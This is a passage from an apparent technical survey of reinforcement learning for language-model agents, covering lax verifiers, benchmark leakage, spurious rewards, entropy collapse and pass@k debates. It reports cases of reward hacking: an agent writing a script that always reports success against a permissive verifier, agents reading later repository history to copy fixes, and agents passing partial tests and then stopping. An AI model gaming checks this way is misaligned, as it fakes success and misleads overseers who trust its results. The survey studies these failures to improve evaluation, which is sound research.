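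To find features that might cause generalisation, Shi and colleagues took five question-answering benchmarks outside mathematics and selected the questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right. They kept the features that were much more active in the reinforcement learning model on these questions in all five benchmarks. This left 50 features for the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 for the larger one.

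Switching these features off in the trained models made them fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Setting the same features to a high fixed value in the original models made them answer 12.5% to 56% of the questions correctly. The effects were in the same direction on two other benchmarks that were not used to choose the features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the original models had the necessary knowledge but did not use it.

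The interventions show that these features affect the answers, but not yet that they specifically control generalisation, because the selection of questions almost guarantees the direction of the result. The trained model got every selected question right and the original model got every one wrong, so any disturbance can only lower the trained model's score and raise the original's. Most of the benchmarks offer four options, so a model that drops a wrong answer and picks one of the other three at random will be right a third of the time. Several of the reported gains are no larger than that. The 56% on SciQ, a set of science questions, is harder to explain this way.

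The selected questions are also not always evidence of generalisation. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B's overall score fell from 77.6% to 76.1% after reinforcement learning. It still got some questions right that it had previously got wrong, and the method counts those as generalisation, although any two slightly different models would differ on some questions. On the same benchmark, the original 4-billion-parameter model scored 20.1%, about what guessing among five options would give, and the trained model scored 50.5%. The features may therefore partly control whether the model answers in the expected form.

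A stronger test would switch off the same number of randomly chosen features with similar activity and score both interventions on all the questions, including those the original model answered correctly. The main results do not include this control. The case for a common mechanism would be much stronger if switching off the chosen features reduced performance on unfamiliar tasks far more than switching off random ones, and had little effect on other tasks.

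## When success is overstated by weak verifiers or leaked test tasks

The generalisation gap is the success rate on training tasks minus the success rate on held-out tasks, so an error in either rate can distort it. A verifier that accepts wrong answers inflates training success, which makes the gap look too large. If the model saw test tasks in pre-training, its held-out success is too high and the gap looks too small.

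Two invented examples show how large these errors can be. Suppose that 60% of an agent's rollouts are correct, both on training tasks and on unseen ones. If the training verifier also passes a third of the wrong rollouts, measured training success is 60 + 40/3, or about 73%. If the verifier for the unseen tasks is accurate, measured success there is 60%, so a 13-point gap appears without any memorisation. Now suppose that both verifiers are accurate and the agent solves 60% of the training tasks but 45% of new ones. If a fifth of the test tasks leaked and the agent solves all of those, measured held-out success is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 45 = 56%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 4.

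A lax verifier also harms the training itself, because it sets the reward. Whenever a wrong rollout passes, GRPO makes it more likely.

### Coding tasks that accept a wrong patch

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such verifiers are in three public collections of coding tasks. Each task has an issue, which describes a bug or missing feature in a code repository; tests that decide the reward; and a gold patch, the reference solution. The agent sees only the issue and the code.

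Before using a task, developers usually check that its tests fail on the original code and pass with the gold patch. This shows that the tests distinguish those two versions, but not how they score other patches. To find out, Liu, Wang and colleagues gave an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B the issue, the tests, the gold patch and a command line. The agent wrote plausible but wrong patches, such as a fix that covers only the reported case, and correct patches that differ from the gold one. The agent then ran all these patches through the program that computes the training reward.

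| Stage or verdict | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 21,099 |
| Passed the usual check | 17,861 |
| Rejected: a plausible wrong patch earned full reward | 5,351 |
| Rejected: the tests demand one particular implementation | 3,143 |
| Rejected: the tests check something other than the issue | 885 |
| Rejected: the gold patch does not fully fix the issue | 926 |
| Lost for other reasons | 56 |
| Kept | 7,500 |

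The tests were thus too loose in 30% of the tasks that had passed the usual check. In one task from Pillow, an image library, the reported bug is that inverting a black-and-white image causes an error, and the requested fix is to flip every pixel. The only test that decides the reward calls the function without checking the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward.

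Tests can also be too strict. Another issue was about an option missing from a help message. The agent's patch added the option but got no credit, because the test requires the function to return the message instead of printing it. Liu, Wang and colleagues kept 7,500 tasks, including 1,233 for which the agent had to rewrite the issue because the tests checked for behaviour that it never mentioned.

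The 30% is the share of tasks counted as loose, and a single wrong patch that passes is enough to count a task as loose. The share of training successes that are false may be different, because an agent in training may rarely write that patch. The agent doing the audit may also have missed shortcuts in tasks it accepted. The rewards come from running the code, but the model itself judges whether a patch is wrong. When the same model later went through the 5,351 tasks to repair their tests, it judged 281 of the test sets adequate after all.

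### Stronger tests lower training success and raise held-out success

For a repair to count, the gold patch had to pass the new tests, the original code had to fail them, and every added check had to follow from the issue or from the software's established behaviour. The model met these conditions for 4,909 tasks, of which 4,889 were usable in training.

Liu, Wang and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B with the original tests and another with the stronger ones, on the same tasks. They evaluated both on 483 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects. Their training procedure retires a task as mastered once all eight rollouts in a group solve it, so the share of retired tasks measures training success.

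| Measure | Original tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks mastered by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |
| Held-out success | at most 55.5% up to step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |

The copy trained with the original tests scored 12 points higher in training but at least 3.6 points lower on the held-out problems. The other copy led at every step the team compared. Elsewhere in *Arctic-SWE*, repeated runs of one training recipe differ by about 2 points, so the held-out difference is probably real, although most of the comparisons use a single run per condition.

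Liu, Wang and colleagues treat the 12 points as an estimate of how much of the mastery measured by the original tests was false. The estimate is rough because the two copies learned from different rewards and so wrote different patches. Some of the stronger tests may also reject correct solutions, since the final check covered only the gold patch and the original code. Scoring the first copy's patches with the stronger tests would give a cleaner estimate.

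In another comparison, discarding bad tasks raised training success. One copy of the model trained on the 7,500 tasks that survived the audit, and another on 7,500 tasks drawn mostly from the rejected ones. The first copy did better on the held-out problems at all five steps compared, and by step 250 it had mastered 35.3% of its training tasks, against 23.8% for the second. Some rejected tasks have verifiers that fail even correct patches, so removing those tasks raises training success, whereas closing loopholes lowers it. A change in training success therefore doesn't show whether the verifiers have improved.

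The benefit is less clear in the longest training runs. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on one collection with its original issues and tests, and 65.0% after training on the audited tasks. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it scored 38.3% both times. The two runs also differed in some training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

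### When the agent can look up the solution

Even perfect tests can overstate success if the agent can find the solution instead of working it out. Most of the training containers included the repository's full history, including the later fix. In one run of a 9-billion-parameter model without safeguards, the share of rollouts with a command that looked at versions after the starting one rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. This raised the average reward by 0.30. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore delete the history and block network access during training and testing.

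The same loophole inflates test results. Qwen3.8-27B solved 39 of 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks with the history and the network open, and 30 of 60 with both closed. It used a loophole in 19 of the 60 open attempts. Sixty attempts are too few to measure the difference well, but Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a larger audit by the software company Cursor, in which closing both routes lowered one frontier model's score from 87.1% to 73.0%.

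### Filtering synthetic terminal environments

Yao and colleagues found an even higher share of flawed tasks in synthetic environments. They had GPT-5.4 read the instruction, verifier and set-up files of each environment in a collection called TMax and assign one of eight verdicts, such as "clean" or a leaked answer. Only 35.8% of the environments were clean, and 40.4% had a verifier that was too weak. In two other collections, 10.1% and 3.3% were clean.

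In one TMax task, the agent must write a program that checks whether a software version meets a condition. The verifier compares it with a reference program that reports success on every input. The agent discovered this, wrote a script that always reports success, and got full reward. In another task, the formula in the instruction gives 0.664799, but the verifier checked for 0.664815 and so rejected the right answer.

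GPT-5.4 audited the environments by reading their files, without running them. As a check, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 120 of the environments without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It found a flaw in 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had called flawed, but agreed that only 6 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had called clean were clean. The filter is thus fairly good at finding bad environments, but many of those it keeps may also be flawed.

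Yao and colleagues also removed the environments that GPT-5.4 could not solve in two attempts, which left about 3,500, less than 30% of the collection. They then trained four Qwen models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on this set, with nearly the same procedure as TMax had used on the full set. The gains from reinforcement learning were on average 106% larger than with the full set on the Terminal-Bench-Lite benchmark, and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

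Better verifiers may be only part of the reason. A task on which every rollout fails gives GRPO no training signal, so removing the hardest tasks would help even if every verifier were perfect. The results for the full set also come from the TMax report, not from new runs under identical conditions.

### Filtering or the penalty for repetition?

The comparison with TMax changes the environments and adds no reward for behaviour, so its gains come from the filtering. For Qwen3-8B, Yao and colleagues' full recipe combines filtering with the penalty for repeated commands. These scores are averages across four benchmarks, out of 100.

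| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.5 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on 3,500 random TMax environments | 17.7 |
| SFT, then the full recipe on the 3,500 filtered environments | 19.4 |

Reinforcement learning on a random sample, with its flaws left in, produced 5.2 points of the full recipe's 6.9-point gain. If that run had no repetition penalty, the remaining 1.7 points are the combined effect of filtering and the penalty. That difference is uncertain because the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.7 points for the random sample and 1.2 for the full recipe.

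In the previous section's comparison of behaviour rewards, only the repetition penalty helped. All runs in that comparison used the filtered environments. Both filtering and the penalty therefore seem to help the 8-billion-parameter model, but these experiments do not show how much each contributes.

An earlier experiment by the same team shows how held-out tasks can fail to reveal a flawed verifier. They trained on TermiGen, the collection with 10.1% clean environments, and gave partial credit for passing some of a task's tests. The training reward and the score on evaluation tasks from the same source both rose. Scores on outside benchmarks improved for an agent with broader SFT but fell for one whose SFT had covered few skills. Yao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the agent learning to satisfy some of the tests and then stop. Held-out tasks from the same source can share the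 verifiers' weaknesses, so the generalisation gap between them and the training tasks can stay small while the agent gets worse at other tasks.

### Mathematics problems the model has already seen

Leaked test tasks inflate scores on held-out tasks. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the beginning of a benchmark problem and let them continue. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, including the condition that 2²⁴ be a perfect nth power, which can't be deduced from the opening words. It then gave the correct answer, 7.

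The table shows how often models reproduced the rest of a problem word for word after seeing the first 60%, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

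Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, which came out after the model. This gap is strong evidence of leakage, because a model that was merely good at guessing how problems end would do well on both. The model may still be able to work out problems it has seen, so the test shows that a score is unreliable but not by how much.

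Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in the Qwen3 series. Many experiments in the earlier sections trained Qwen models on mathematics, so the models' scores on older mathematics benchmarks may partly reflect recall. The risk is smaller where researchers scrambled the facts, as Lv and colleagues did with the places in Beijing.

### Gains from random rewards

Experiments with meaningless rewards suggest that recall can raise a model's score by different amounts before and after training, in which case it doesn't cancel out of the transfer gain. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using several rewards that had little or no connection to correctness. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

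| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned at random, with no information about mathematics, produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. However, random rewards almost always failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

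In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the clipping in GRPO. Random advantages are positive as often as negative, so without clipping they would cancel out on average. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token (a word or piece of a word) with a probability of 0.85. With the clipping parameter ε at 0.2, positive advantages would be clipped only above 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which a probability cannot reach. Negative advantages are clipped below 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, where only positive ones still have an effect and push the probability back up. The likely token therefore tends to become likelier, so random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. A token at 0.5 has reachable limits on both sides, at 0.4 and 0.6, and shows no such drift.

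Researchers disagree about what the Qwen model already tends to write. Wu and colleagues argue that it writes memorised answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also describes the effect as activating memorisation shortcuts. Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit of reasoning in Python code without running it. Before training, 60.9% of answers with such code were correct, compared with 28.0% of answers without it. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even with spurious rewards.

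To rule out recall, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems of five or ten steps from random numbers. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, until it beat the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement. Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage explains the gains on MATH-500. But the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. Their answers are long decimals, the reward depends on how close the answer is to the correct one, and writing code without running it helps little with such calculations. The experiment shows that random rewards do not teach arithmetic, but not whether the gains on MATH-500 came from stored answers or useful habits.

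Comparing two years of the same exam is fairer. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the model's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This is consistent with the model recalling problems from the older exam, although each exam is so short that one problem is worth 3.3 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead explains the effect of random rewards through clipping and entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. It uses training data that its authors believe Qwen2.5-Math had never seen, but the model could still have seen the test problems.

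Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that this paper and several similar ones underestimate the untrained models, which may account for part of the gain. According to Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the research, the starting accuracy should have been about 64.3% instead of 49.4%. If the final scores stand, the gain from coin-flip rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from rewarding correct answers shrinks from 29.1 to 14.2. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the untrained model did much better without the official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain was adaptation to that format. A transfer gain on a leaked benchmark can therefore combine new skill, easier recall and adaptation to the chat format.

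### Leaked benchmarks for coding agents

Coding benchmarks are especially prone to contamination because their issues and solutions come from public repositories. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact problem details for some tasks.

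The same benchmark also understates success. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 93 professional developers had screened the benchmark's tasks before release. In July 2026, OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of the replacement benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks and prevents agents from looking up solutions during the test. However, the public fixes are still older than the models, so the models may have memorised them.

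Liu, Wang and colleagues found no SWE-bench Verified task in the Arctic-SWE training sets, but their check did not cover Qwen3.5-4B's pre-training data. The comparison between original and stronger tests is still fairly reliable, because both copies started from the same model. The absolute scores are less reliable, because the model may have seen some of the test tasks in pre-training.

Researchers have adapted the truncation test to code. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), the model gets the task's identifier and a few fragments of the issue, without access to the repository. Experts reveal more fragments round by round and check whether the model produces specific details it has not yet seen. In other tests, the model has to give the path of the file that needs changing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled such paths up to 76% of the time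 on SWE-bench and up to 53% on other repositories. The other repositories are a necessary control because many file names are easy to guess.

Comparing an agent's successful patches with the gold patch is a weaker test of memorisation, because a model that remembers where the bug is and how to fix it can still write the fix in its own way. *SWE Atlas* (2026) made this comparison for its own tasks and found no cluster of near-identical patches, which is evidence against word-for-word copying.

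Fresh tasks avoid most of these problems. Some benchmarks include only tasks created after a model's training cutoff. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has experts write original tasks, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private and checks for overlap with 93 public data sets. A lower score on fresh tasks does not by itself measure leakage, because the new tasks may be harder. Testing a second model that had seen neither the old tasks nor the new ones would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

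## How limited exploration narrows what an agent learns

An agent can learn a narrow set of behaviours from correct rewards, even when accurate verifiers and fresh test tasks make the measured gap trustworthy. GRPO trains only on the agent's own rollouts, so it can strengthen an approach only if the agent tries it. For example, a WebShop agent that never goes back from an unsuitable product never earns a reward for going back, though the next shop may require it.

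Exploration means trying different approaches. An agent gets little feedback on approaches it rarely tries. An approach that it uses in 20% of its rollouts is absent from 17% of groups of eight rollouts, and one that it uses in 1% is absent from 92% (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92).

### Groups that give no learning signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all rollouts fail or all succeed, because every reward then equals the mean and Rᵢ − mean(R) is 0. The advantage is this difference divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator or set the advantage to 0.

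If an agent succeeds with probability p and makes n independent attempts, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 8% at p = 0.01, 34% at p = 0.05 and 99% at p = 0.5. The chance falls as the task becomes easy, returning to 34% at p = 0.95.

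Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, measured how often every rollout in a group fails early in training. On several long tasks, 96.5% of the rollouts they sampled from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed, and 85.6% of the groups contained no success. Yet human annotators and a strong language model judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed rollouts were informative, for example because they were valid or made measurable progress. GRPO learns nothing from these actions if the whole group fails.

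A larger model would usually fail less often, but Liu and colleagues' results with an 8-billion-parameter model in SciWorld show that size doesn't guarantee this. Identical rewards also ended Patel's memory experiment late in training.

Groups with identical rewards can still change the model if the training objective contains other terms, such as a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted training tasks by how much the rewards varied within each group. The part of the update that came from rewards grew with this variation, while the part from the other terms was about the same size for all tasks. When rewards hardly vary, the other terms dominate the update and change the model in ways unrelated to the task.

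### How training reduces variety

Policy entropy measures how varied the model's choices are. For a single choice it is

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the options and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely actions give an entropy of 0.69. If training raises one of them to 95%, entropy falls to 0.20, and the agent tries the other action only once in twenty attempts.

Entropy falls when training rewards actions the model is already likely to take. *PEAR* (2025) cites a finding by Cui and colleagues that an update reduces entropy when an action has both a high probability and a high advantage. Rewarding an unlikely action raises entropy at first, but the model seldom produces such an action.

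In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the relation between entropy H and test performance R:

R = −a × e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, a fall in entropy from 1 to 0.2 raises accuracy from 16% to 46%. A further fall to zero would raise it only to 50%, the ceiling of b − a. On this account, the model's accuracy improves only as its entropy falls, so it stops improving when no entropy is left.

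The formula describes training runs on reasoning problems, with no steps taken to keep entropy up. Adding entropy would not necessarily raise the ceiling, because random variation also increases entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models also become more poorly calibrated as they lose entropy, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy less closely.

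When an agent's responses lose variety during training, its performance can collapse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the echo trap in *RAGEN*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in three small environments: Sokoban; Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole; and Bandit, where it chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs and names such as "Teacher" and "Engineer". In Bandit and Sokoban, success rose and then collapsed. Early in Bandit training, the agent reasoned in varied ways about what the names might mean for the payoffs, but later it repeated the same phrases.

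These are the warning signs in the runs with proximal policy optimisation.

| Environment | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Sudden jump in update size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | drops sharply at step 40 | collapses at step 90 | step 90 |
| Bandit | lowest around step 70 | peaks at step 120 | step 170 |
| Sokoban | collapses near step 10 | collapses near step 10 | step 110 |

The spread of rewards shrank about 50 steps before collapse in Frozen Lake and Bandit, but gave no advance warning in Sokoban. Once the update size jumped, recovery was unlikely. Entropy is harder to interpret because it declined steadily in healthy runs too, though sudden rises or erratic changes often accompanied collapse. A 3-billion-parameter model trained in WebShop did not collapse, perhaps because its existing knowledge of shopping was enough to earn high rewards from the start.

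High entropy can also hide a failure. *RAGEN-2* describes agents whose reasoning looks varied but would fit any task equally well, and calls this template collapse. The paper splits the variety of the reasoning Z into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The second part, H(Z | X), is the variety among several attempts at the same task X, which ordinary entropy measures track. The first part, the mutual information I(X; Z), is how much the reasoning reveals about the task it belongs to. To estimate it, the researchers take a batch of, say, 64 tasks and calculate which task makes each piece of reasoning most likely. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the task, this method identifies the right task only by chance, 1.6% of the time.

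Across training runs, one such estimate correlated with final success at 0.39, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative, between −0.11 and −0.14. Although 0.39 is only a moderate correlation, the comparison shows that entropy alone is a poor measure of useful exploration.

### Agents that settle too early

Exploration also matters within a single rollout, when an agent has to find out how something works before it can act well. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested this with a row of coloured buttons, each with its own average reward. The agent presses 50 times and sees the result of each press, so it should try every button before settling on one.

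Given ten buttons, Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried only 65% of them on average, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses. With twenty buttons, even the largest models left 55% untried. They used a greedy strategy, repeatedly pressing the best button they had found so far. Without written reasoning, all the models tried only about a quarter of the buttons when there were ten.

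Better reasoning alone would not fix this. The 27-billion-parameter model reasoned correctly about the choice in 87% of cases, according to the paper's text (the figures in its breakdown add up to 90%). But when its reasoning was correct, 64% of its actions were still greedy and only about 24% were optimal.

These results describe models before reinforcement learning. Training then made them explore more and act on their reasoning more often, though they still explored too little. This is compatible with the loss of entropy in other experiments. In the button task, a press that reveals a better button leads to higher rewards later in the same rollout, so training can reward exploration. In a task where the agent already knows a route to the reward, looking around only uses up turns.

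### Why unseen tasks suffer most

Once an agent has found one approach that works on its training tasks, it no longer needs to explore to do well on them. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang et al., 2023) illustrates this with a small grid, an example that *Explore-Go* (2024) repeats. In training, the agent always starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the top right. In the test, the agent starts in the lower left.

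Suppose the grid has five rows and five columns. The agent needs only four moves to the right, so it can earn the full reward after learning what to do in the top row. It may not have learned what to do in the other 20 squares, including the one where the test begins. An agent that had explored more of the grid during training would also have learned to reach the goal from that square. Both agents do equally well in training, and the difference shows only in the test.

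A new maze is harder because none of its squares appeared in training. Jiang and colleagues argue that exploration can still help if the network represents places in different mazes in similar ways. The agent may then be able to apply what it learned in a dead end off its usual route to a dead end in the new maze. A language model already has general knowledge, so it may not need to visit every square to know that the goal is up and to the right. It is more likely to lack knowledge specific to the environment, such as what an error message means or how to undo a step.

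Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give a second reason. A limited set of training tasks leaves the agent uncertain about how an unseen task works, even if it can see everything in front of it. In effect, the agent can't tell from its observations which of several possible environments it is in. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable decision problem in which the uncertainty comes from too little experience.

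Suppose an agent has to find a key in one of three drawers, and opening a wrong drawer uses only one turn. It has learned which drawer holds the key in each training house. In a new house, its best guess is right 60% of the time. If it keeps opening the same drawer, it finds the key in 60% of new houses. If it tries the other drawers after a failure, it always finds the key within three turns. In training, the first guess is always right, so both strategies earn the same reward and training does not favour the better one.

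Agents in the language-model experiments also often repeat failed actions. Xi and colleagues' ALFWorld agent repeated nearly the same search in SearchQA until it failed, and Gu and colleagues' agents kept typing commands that no longer existed. These cases fit the theory, but nobody has shown that more exploration in training would have prevented them.

### New abilities or greater reliability

If an agent learns only from approaches it already tries, reinforcement learning might only make existing abilities more reliable. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. From n attempts with c successes, they estimate it as

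pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n.

Suppose two hypothetical agents attempt the same 100 tasks. One solves 60 of them every time and never solves the rest, while the other has a 5% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, the first agent solves 60% of the tasks and the second solves 5% on average. With 64 attempts per task, the first still solves 60%, but the second solves about 96% at least once.

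Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming with their base models. The trained models tended to do better with few attempts at a problem, but with many attempts the base models caught up or overtook them. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and the range of solvable problems often shrank as training continued. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which the model learns from a stronger model's solutions, could expand the range, as one would expect if the range is limited by what the model tries by itself.

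Replies soon followed. *ProRL* (2025) reports that much longer training on a diverse set of tasks does expand the range of problems a model can solve. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) argues that models learn new skills by combining old ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for ordering training problems by difficulty.

One weakness of the measure is that a model given enough attempts may reach the right final answer by luck, which favours the more varied base model. This is less of a problem in agent tasks, because a correct result usually requires a sequence of correct actions.

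### Tests on agents disagree

Three studies from 2026 applied pass@k to agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer questions using a search tool. They trained another copy on expert rollouts for the same 200 training questions. The hardest test questions require two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who directed the film.

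The table gives the results on 100 new questions of this kind, with up to five searches per attempt.

| Model | Success with one attempt | Questions solved at least once in 64 attempts | Different search sequences per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.3% | 77 | 40.1 |
| GRPO | 33.5% | 81 | 45.5 |
| SFT | 27.4% | 73 | 14.7 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent can do, but their evidence is suggestive at best. The GRPO agent solved five questions that the untrained agent never solved and lost one, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time. In separate runs with limits of two, three and five searches, the GRPO agent solved 80, 78 and 81 questions, so the noise is nearly as large as the net gain of four. The difference between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is better supported, since the GRPO agent solved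 nine questions that the SFT agent did not, with only one the other way round. The SFT agent's searches varied little, probably because its demonstrations all followed the same template.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on Frozen Lake, function calling, database queries and a programming environment where the agent submits code, sees the test results and revises the code. The trained models stayed ahead of the untrained ones with up to 128 attempts per task.

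The advantage depended on having enough turns. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@8, in per cent, with the full number of turns and with a quarter of that number.

| Environment | Untrained, quarter | GRPO, quarter | Untrained, full | GRPO, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Programming | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| Function calling | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
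| Database queries | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Training mostly improved the agent's recovery from mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues gave both 4-billion-parameter models the same situations from ordinary rollouts, the trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% of the Frozen Lake situations and 46.8% of the programming ones. After a deliberately inserted error, it chose the better action in 65.7% of situations in Frozen Lake and 67.3% in programming. It also finished the task more often from these error states, with success rates of 51.3% against 38.6% in Frozen Lake and 38.5% against 22.9% in programming.

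Their analysis of another environment, a command-line benchmark, suggests how an agent can succeed at new tasks without learning new actions. The untrained model assigned a reasonable probability to most of the trained agent's individual actions, but a very low probability to the whole sequence. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 70% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, and 128 attempts would give it about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. At 95% per step, it would finish 36% of the time. Greater reliability at each step therefore looks like a new ability in a pass@k test, and part of the dispute is about whether it should count as one.

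*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 published base models with their post-trained versions on WebShop and two tests of tool use. The post-trained versions usually did better with one attempt, but the base models gained more from repeated attempts in 36 of 42 comparisons. In WebShop, the base version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the post-trained version solved 56%. Post-training raised the share of tasks the model solved every time from 0% to 26%, but also raised the share it never solved from 12% to 44%.

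This comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning and other steps that the developers have not fully disclosed. The base models also used a more tolerant command format, because they often could not use the tools without it. Oh and colleagues kept the post-trained models on each benchmark's standard format because they performed worse with the tolerant one.

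Their own training runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Frozen Lake are better evidence. Proximal policy optimisation raised success with one attempt from 26.3% to 63.7%, but lowered the share of tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) from 89.1% to 74.1%. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that trained models still did better than the original models at 128 attempts in the same kind of environment.

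The number of turns may explain part of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 70 turns in Frozen Lake, while Oh and colleagues followed the *RAGEN* set-up, in which the original agents had at most five. A trained agent is better at recovering from mistakes, which helps more in a long rollout, while a lucky sequence of moves matters more in a short one. The base models also differ, and Zhu and colleagues sampled at a fairly low temperature, which makes likely choices even more likely and so reduces the untrained model's variety. Running both sets of models under the same turn limits and temperatures would show how much each of these matters.

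### Remedies that change how the agent explores

In the small grid example, the setup itself links exploration to success on unseen tasks. For language-model agents, the best evidence comes from experiments that change exploration during training and then test the agents in the same environment. The claim that more exploration would help in a completely different environment is still mostly an inference.

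Oh and colleagues provide the most direct experiment. Their method keeps a running estimate of the agent's success rate on each training task and uses it to set the temperature for the next group of rollouts. The temperature is

T = τ^h

where h runs from 1 for a task the agent never solves, through 0 at a target success rate, to −1 for a task it always solves. With τ = 1.5, the temperature is 1.5 for the hardest tasks and 0.67 for the easiest. The agent thus varies its approach where it fails and keeps to it where it succeeds. At test time the method is switched off.

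The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Environment | Training | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | None | 20.7 | 76.6 |
| Sokoban | PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 |
| Sokoban | PPO, adapted temperature | 61.1 | 69.7 |
| Sokoban | GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 |
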